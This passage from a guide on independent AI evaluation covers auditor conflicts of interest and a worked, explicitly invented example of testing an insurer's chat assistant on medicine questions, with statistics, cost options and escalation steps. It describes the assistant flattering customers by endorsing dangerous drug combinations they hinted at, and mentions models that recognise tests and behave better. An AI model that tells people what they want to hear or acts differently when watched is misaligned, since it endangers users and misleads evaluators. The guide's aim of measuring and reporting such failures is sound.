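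A public registry can help clients and journalists see who audits AI systems, and it gives the state a list from which to remove bad auditors. By itself, it doesn't change an auditor's incentives. California could do more with its registry, for example by publishing how much of each auditor's revenue comes from its largest client and what else the auditor sells to that client.

### What Anthropic and Accenture could change now

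Anthropic could reduce the pressure on Faculty without waiting for a pooled fund. It could commit several years of fees in advance, with no right to cancel because of a finding, and publish the reason if it ended the contract early. The two companies could disclose the fee and the value of their other business with each other. Accenture could bar anyone who sells Claude services from reading Faculty's drafts or influencing its evaluators' pay and promotion.

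Anthropic could also adopt the repeat measurements used in Gujarat, since it already has a second evaluator on site, one it doesn't pay. METR, or another group with no stake in Accenture's success, could rerun a random fifth of Faculty's tests on the same model versions. Faculty's staff would know that someone might check any result they reported. This would cost little compared with the sums the companies have announced, though METR would need enough staff for the extra work.

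These steps would still leave Accenture with a large commercial interest in Claude's success. A firm in that position should not call itself an independent evaluator until it has given up the business that creates the interest. It can still do valuable testing as a paid contractor, as many firms do, and Anthropic can benefit from its knowledge of banks and hospitals. Anthropic should then describe the work as its own testing with outside help, and leave the independent evaluation to a firm with no other business tied to Claude.

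## A worked example of reporting to a client who wants to save money

The report has to help a busy client make a decision, no matter who pays the evaluator. In the example below, the insurer, its assistant and the test results are invented, but the studies and official guidance are real.

A health insurer wants a chat assistant to take over 200,000 conversations a month from its staff. The insurer would save $4 per conversation, or $800,000 a month. Most of the conversations are about claims and cover, but a fifth of them, 40,000 a month, are about medicines. The launch is three weeks away, and the head of customer service has already put the saving in next year's budget.

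The evaluator, a small firm on a fixed fee, asks the assistant 1,200 ordinary questions about medicines. Two pharmacists grade the answers and count one as dangerous if following it could cause serious harm. They find six dangerous answers. In one case, a customer on warfarin, a blood thinner, writes that only ibuprofen helps his back and that a few days surely can't hurt. The assistant agrees and suggests taking it with food, although the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. In the other five conversations, the customer also hinted at the answer they wanted, and the assistant gave it.

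### From six answers to 200 a month

Six dangerous answers in 1,200 is a rate of 0.5%. To estimate the number of failures in use, the evaluator multiplies this rate by the expected number of conversations, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does. For 40,000 conversations a month, the estimate is 200 dangerous answers.

A different 1,200 questions might have produced three failures or ten, so the evaluator also needs a range. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.18% to 1.09%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to harmful outputs. If the true rate were above 1.09%, a test of this size would find six or fewer failures less than 2.5% of the time. If it were below 0.18%, the test would find six or more less than 2.5%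 of the time. The plausible range is about 70 to 435 dangerous answers a month.

Many spreadsheets use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution. Here it would give 0.10% to 0.90%, or 40 to 360 answers a month, which makes the worst plausible case look milder. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this formula for small tests and recommends more reliable alternatives. Six failures are few enough to cause the same problem, even though the insurer's test isn't small. With no failures, the formula would give a range of zero to zero.

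The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If the evaluator had written 300 questions and asked each in four slightly different ways, one weakness could account for four of the six failures, and the true uncertainty would be greater.

The estimate also depends on what counts as dangerous. If the pharmacists disagreed about whether two more answers were dangerous, the report should give both results, 200 a month without the disputed answers and 267 with them.

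### Why the questions must resemble real ones

The figure of 200 a month holds only if customers ask the same sorts of questions as the evaluator did. Suppose the evaluator had asked only questions in which the customer was mistaken about a medicine, and the assistant had failed 60 of 1,200, or 5%. Applying that rate to all 40,000 questions would give an estimate of 2,000 dangerous answers a month. But if only a tenth of real medicine questions contain such a mistake, and the assistant handles the rest safely, the true number is 200. Testing with questions copied from the insurer's own help pages could make the estimate too low, because the assistant probably knows those answers best.

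The evaluator therefore draws the 1,200 questions at random from last year's conversations between customers and staff, after the insurer has removed identifying details. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar method, which replays past conversations with a new model in place of the old one to predict how often the new model will misbehave after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical error in the insurer's case would put the true number at about 133 or 300 instead of the predicted 200. Some errors were much larger. When the frequency of a behaviour changed substantially between models, the method predicted the new rate better than deliberately difficult prompts did.

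Realistic questions also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual as a result. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but it recognised traditional test sets almost every time.

If the insurer refuses to share past conversations, the evaluator can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used a public collection from 2023 and 2024 to predict failure rates in ChatGPT to within a factor of about three on average. That is accurate enough for a manager to know whether to expect dozens of dangerous answers or thousands. The method would be less reliable here, because few people in a general collection are writing to their insurer.

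Even the insurer's own records are an imperfect guide to what customers will ask a machine, because they may ask it things they would be embarrassed to ask a person. The confidence interval covers only the chance variation in which questions the evaluator drew, so the report has to mention this problem separately.

### Testing the staff on the same questions

The insurer's manager may ask whether staff do any better, and the evaluator should be able to answer. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) suggests comparing a system with equivalent human performance when no absolute standard exists.

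People can answer questions surprisingly badly. In 2004 the US Congress's audit office, GAO, made 420 test calls to the Medicare help line. It received accurate answers to 61% and inaccurate ones to 29%, and the rest went unanswered. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, graders marked 17.3% of experts' answers incorrect, compared with 5.4% of chatbots'. *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* put questions about radiotherapy to a model and three clinicians. A reviewer judged 16% of the model's answers and 13% of the clinicians' potentially harmful, but with only 50 questions, that difference could easily be chance.

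These results don't show how often this insurer's staff give dangerous advice. The evaluator should ask staff the same 1,200 questions, ideally through callers the staff believe are customers, and have the same pharmacists grade the answers without knowing who gave them. If staff give two dangerous answers in the test, they would give about 67 a month, and keeping them on medicine questions rather than using the assistant would prevent about 133 dangerous answers a month. If they give 12 in the test, they would give about 400 a month, and the assistant would be the safer choice, though both would need improvement.

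### The client's options and what they cost

The evaluator can now compare the choices open to the insurer:

| Option | Monthly saving | Dangerous answers a month from the assistant | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch unchanged | $800,000 | 200 (plausibly 70 to 435) | Customers may come to serious harm |
| Send medicine questions to staff | $640,000 | None, if the sorting works | Staff make mistakes too |
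| Launch a stricter version | $800,000 | None in 1,200 new tests, but possibly as many as 100 | About 3,600 people a month get no answer |
| Launch the stricter version and pass refused questions to staff | $785,600 | As above | Some customers wait longer |

By sending medicine questions to staff, the insurer gives up $160,000 a month in savings. If staff gave no dangerous answers, it would pay $800 for each one prevented. At the staff rate of two dangerous answers in 1,200, it would pay $1,200 for each one prevented. The insurer also pays for its customers' treatment, so if a hospital stay costs $20,000, preventing eight stays a month would recover the $160,000.

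This option needs its own test, because the assistant has to recognise a medicine question before passing it on. A customer might ask about a claim and add at the end that she has stopped taking her tablets. If the assistant misses 2% of medicine questions, it will still answer 800 a month, about four of them dangerously.

The insurer's engineers may not be able to produce the stricter version just by adding a line to the assistant's instructions. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o only that it was allowed to refuse, it rejected 31 of their 50 false requests about medicines, up from none, but still complied with the other 19. The evaluator should test any repair on new questions.

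Suppose the stricter version gives no dangerous answers in 1,200 new tests. This is good news, but the failure rate could still be as high as 0.25%. A quick way to find this limit is the rule of three, which medical researchers use when a trial reveals no side effects. As *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains, the upper 95% limit is three divided by the number of people studied, and here 3 / 1,200 = 0.25%. The exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives almost the same result:

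1 − 0.05^(1/1,200) = 0.249%

At 40,000 conversations a month, that is up to 100 dangerous answers. This limit is one-sided, but the range of 70 to 435 is two-sided. A two-sided range for the stricter version would have an upper limit of about 123, and the evaluator should use that figure if the report compares the two ranges directly.

The evaluator would need about 12,000 tests without a failure to bring the one-sided limit down to 10 a month. Software can run that many tests overnight, but two pharmacists cannot grade the answers that quickly. The evaluator could use another model to pick out suspicious answers for the pharmacists to grade, and have them check a random sample of the rest.

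The stricter version also refuses 9% of harmless questions, or about 3,600 a month. Someone who only wanted to know whether to take an antibiotic with food may give up or guess. Passing these people to staff costs $14,400 and solves most of the problem.

The insurer may have an even cheaper option. Suppose five of the six failures came from the 240 questions about combining medicines. The insurer could send only questions of that kind to staff, about 8,000 a month, for $32,000. Based on the test results, the assistant would then give about 33 dangerous answers a month. But the evaluator noticed this pattern only after seeing the failures, and one failure in the remaining 960 questions is compatible with as many as 185 dangerous answers a month. The insurer should try this option only after a fresh test.

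The evaluator advises the client to launch on time for everything except medicines, have staff keep answering medicine questions, and continue testing the stricter version. This assumes that staff do clearly better than the current assistant. Delaying the whole launch by two weeks would cost about $373,000, while leaving out medicines for those two weeks would cost only about $75,000. A manager who expects the evaluator to demand a postponement may be relieved.

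### Telling the client before the report is finished

The evaluator should not save a serious danger for the final report. As soon as the pharmacists confirm the warfarin answer, the evaluator should call the client's contact and send a short message the same day:

> "Today the assistant told a test customer on warfarin that he could take ibuprofen for a few days. The combination can cause serious bleeding, and two pharmacists have confirmed that the answer is dangerous. We have asked 210 of our 1,200 questions, so we don't yet know how often this happens. Please don't let the assistant answer medicine questions until we know. The conversation is attached, and we will send you a first count on Friday."

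The evaluator admits in the message that the failure rate is unknown. Waiting for that figure would use up a week that the engineers could spend looking for the cause. If the assistant were already serving customers, even in a small trial, the evaluator should insist on speaking that day to someone who can switch it off.

An urgent message can be a false alarm, and a client who receives one about every odd answer will soon stop reading them. The evaluator and client can avoid this by agreeing in advance which failures are urgent. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends identifying failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, then repairing and retesting until they no longer occur. This insurer's list should include dangerous advice about medicines. The client also has to agree to a minimum number of questions, because a flawed system could pass such a test if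 it were asked very few. If a system fails on 0.5% of questions, a 50-question test has a 78% chance of finding no failures.

### A first page that a manager can act on

The head of customer service may read only one page of the report, so that page has to contain the decision, the evidence and the advice. It could read:

> **Should the assistant answer customers' questions about medicines? Please decide by Friday.** We advise you to launch on time for all other questions and to keep staff answering medicine questions for now. We asked version 2.3 of the assistant 1,200 medicine questions, drawn at random from last year's customer conversations. Six answers could have caused serious harm. At 40,000 medicine conversations a month, we estimate 200 dangerous answers a month (95% confidence interval: 70 to 435). For example, the assistant told a customer on warfarin that taking ibuprofen for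 back pain would be fine for a few days. This combination can cause serious bleeding. Keeping staff on medicine questions would reduce your saving from $800,000 to $640,000 a month. Page 2 compares this with a stricter version of the assistant. We tested only questions in English, and we do not know how many customers would follow a dangerous answer. You paid us a fixed fee, and we have no other business with you. The person who accepts the remaining risk signs below, giving their name, their position, the date, and the date of the next review.

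The page has one sample failure because a manager can picture a man with a bad back more easily than a rate of 0.5%. The evaluator should choose a typical failure, not the most shocking one, and put all six failures in an appendix.

The last line makes someone at the insurer responsible for the decision to launch. PwC's criticism of Robodebt stayed in a draft, so nobody at the department had to accept or reject it. The insurer's signatory should have the authority to stop the launch, which probably rules out the project manager. The signature should also expire, perhaps after three months or whenever the developer updates the model.

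The insurer's lawyers may dislike this line because a signed page would be awkward in court. They have a point, but the company will know about the danger whether or not anyone signs. If nobody will sign, the evaluator should write to the most senior person who has received the report and record that the risk has no owner. A signature doesn't make the decision right, because the customers who would take the ibuprofen haven't agreed to the risk.

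### Why counts are better than words

Readers interpret words such as "rare" very differently. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* and found that average interpretations of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%. European rules for medicine leaflets reserve the word for side effects that occur in 0.01% to 0.1% of cases. In one experiment with 120 patients on statins, those who read "rare" put the risk at 18.0% on average, compared with 2.1% for those who saw the equivalent number, according to *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*.

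People in these studies mostly overestimated risks that were described in words. "Rare" might therefore frighten one manager into cancelling a useful product, while another who wants the $800,000 might take it to mean "never". The evaluator can't tell which kind of manager will read the report.

Giving a number doesn't guarantee that the client will understand the risk. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of ten studies, found that only between 9% and 50% of participants who received a number could then give the correct probability. Almost all this research concerns patients and medicines, not managers and software. A later review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), found only weak evidence about which format patients prefer. The evaluator can quickly check whether the report is clear by asking someone outside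 the project to read the first page and say how many dangerous answers to expect each month.

*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), from Europe's food safety authority, recommends frequencies such as "1 in 20" for how often something happens, because readers can confuse a percentage of cases with a percentage of certainty. It recommends stating the probability for every range and prefers "central estimate" to "best estimate", which can make readers fix on one number. It also advises against "about" and "up to", since people disagree about how much these words allow.

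In the insurer's report, the rate is 1 in 200 and the monthly total is also 200, so a hurried reader could easily confuse them. Writing the rate as "six in 1,200" is safer on the first page.

### What official guidance says to disclose

In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI Safety Institute sets out the minimum that evaluators should disclose. They should explain the test's purpose and method, identify the exact system and settings, describe the uncertainty and limits, and declare any conflict of interest. ISED wants almost every evaluation to include confidence intervals. In its example, a model scores 83 out of 100 with an interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

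UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute recommends being clear about which decision the work will inform, who will make it, and what result would change the next step. Before testing, the evaluator can ask the insurer, "How many dangerous answers a month would make you keep staff on medicines?" If the manager says 20 in January, they will find it harder to call 200 acceptable in March.

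OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to specify the claim that a test supports. The insurer's test supports a claim about ordinary customers, but it reveals little about how the assistant would respond to someone trying to trick it into helping with an overdose. The evaluator should state this limit in the report.

ISED also advises giving different readers different amounts of detail, and withholding anything that would help an attacker. That reason for secrecy hardly applies in the insurer's case, because any customer might ask the six questions. The engineers should get all six conversations in full, with the settings. Everyone else can have the conversations with the customers' personal details removed.

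The guidance is incomplete where the insurer most needs help. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* does not cover how to test how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, or how to interpret results. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should test such tendencies. ISED describes what a good report contains but not how quickly to warn the client or who should accept the risk. Evaluators have to settle those points in the contract.

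### Rewriting an evasive finding

An evaluator who is worried about upsetting the client might describe the result like this:

> "The assistant performed strongly overall. On rare occasions, its responses on medical topics showed opportunities for better calibration between helpfulness and caution."

The first sentence is true, since 99.5% of the answers were not dangerous. The second is hard to call false. But a manager who read both would have no idea that the assistant could put someone in hospital. A plain version is barely longer:

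> "In 6 of 1,200 tests, the assistant gave customers medicine advice that could seriously harm them. Each time, it told them what they seemed to want to hear. We estimate 200 such answers a month at your planned volume (95% confidence interval: 70 to 435). We advise against letting this version answer medicine questions."

The plain version is also fairer to the insurer, because its engineers can look for a tendency to please customers, whereas "better calibration" could mean almost anything. The evaluator can put praise for the assistant in the next paragraph, where it won't hide the danger.

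### Answering the client's objections

The head of customer service will probably reply that the failures are rare, but at this volume there would be nearly seven a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about developers' models, which may behave safely in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information once they handle billions of requests. A dangerous answer doesn't always lead to an injury. Some customers will check with a pharmacist, and others will take the tablets and be fine. If one in 20 came to harm, there would be 10 injuries a month. Nobody has measured that proportion, so the evaluator should give it only as an illustration.

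The manager may also point out that customers in a trial liked the assistant. They probably did, and that is a good reason to keep it for claims and appointments. But high ratings don't show that the assistant is safe, because the man with the bad back would have rated it highly too.

A disclaimer would cost less than $160,000 a month. The insurer could add a line under every answer telling customers to consult a professional. This might help in a lawsuit, but the assistant would still be telling a customer that ibuprofen is fine. The evaluator can offer to test the disclaimer by showing the warfarin conversation to 200 people, half of them with the disclaimer, and asking whether they would take the tablets in the customer's place. If 70 of 100 would take them without the disclaimer and 62 of 100 with it, the 200 dangerous answers would do about as much harm with the disclaimer as 177 do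 now. A much larger effect would change the advice, and the evaluator should be willing to say so.

The manager may finally argue that competitors already use a similar assistant. Even if they do, they may send medicine questions to a pharmacist. If a competitor's assistant is open to the public and its terms allow testing, the evaluator can ask it the six questions that the insurer's assistant failed, several times each. If it handles them safely, the insurer learns that a better product is possible. If it also fails, the fault may lie in a model that both companies use, and the insurer should let the evaluator tell the model's developer.

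A stronger objection, which the manager might not think of, is that some customers who now wait 40 minutes on the phone give up. For them, an instant answer could be better than none, even with a 1 in 200 chance of being dangerous. The evaluator should find out how many callers hang up. If many do, the case for the stricter version improves, because it would help most of them immediately and pass the rest to staff.

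### If the client launches unchanged

The insurer may read all this and launch the original version anyway. The evaluator should first confirm that the company made this decision, rather than a project manager with a deadline acting alone. The evaluator then follows the agreed order of escalation, starting with senior management and the board. Three internal steps of two working days each take about eight calendar days, and the assistant would give about 53 dangerous answers in that time. The evaluator should therefore start escalating when the client first signals that it will ignore the advice, rather than on launch day.

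At each step, the evaluator can ask for something smaller than a withdrawal. Within an hour, the insurer could block questions about combining medicines. It could also let the pharmacists read a random sample of 2,000 medicine conversations in the first month. If the estimate is right, they should find about ten dangerous answers. If they find none, the danger is probably lower than the test indicated, and the evaluator should tell the client this. If they find any, the insurer can contact those customers before they take another dose.

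If the insurer uses the evaluator's name to reassure people and won't correct the announcement, the evaluator should correct it publicly. The evaluator should also decline further work on the product, except to repair it or to find customers at risk.

If the board does nothing, the evaluator should take legal advice and report the danger to an authority with power over health insurers or patient safety. This is justified here because the harm is serious, two pharmacists have confirmed the evidence, and the company has had a cheap alternative in writing for weeks.

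As a last step, the evaluator could warn customers that the assistant sometimes gives dangerous advice about medicines and that they should ask a pharmacist before they start, stop or combine any. In the warning, the evaluator should also tell them not to stop taking a prescribed medicine out of alarm, since that could hurt more of them than the assistant would.
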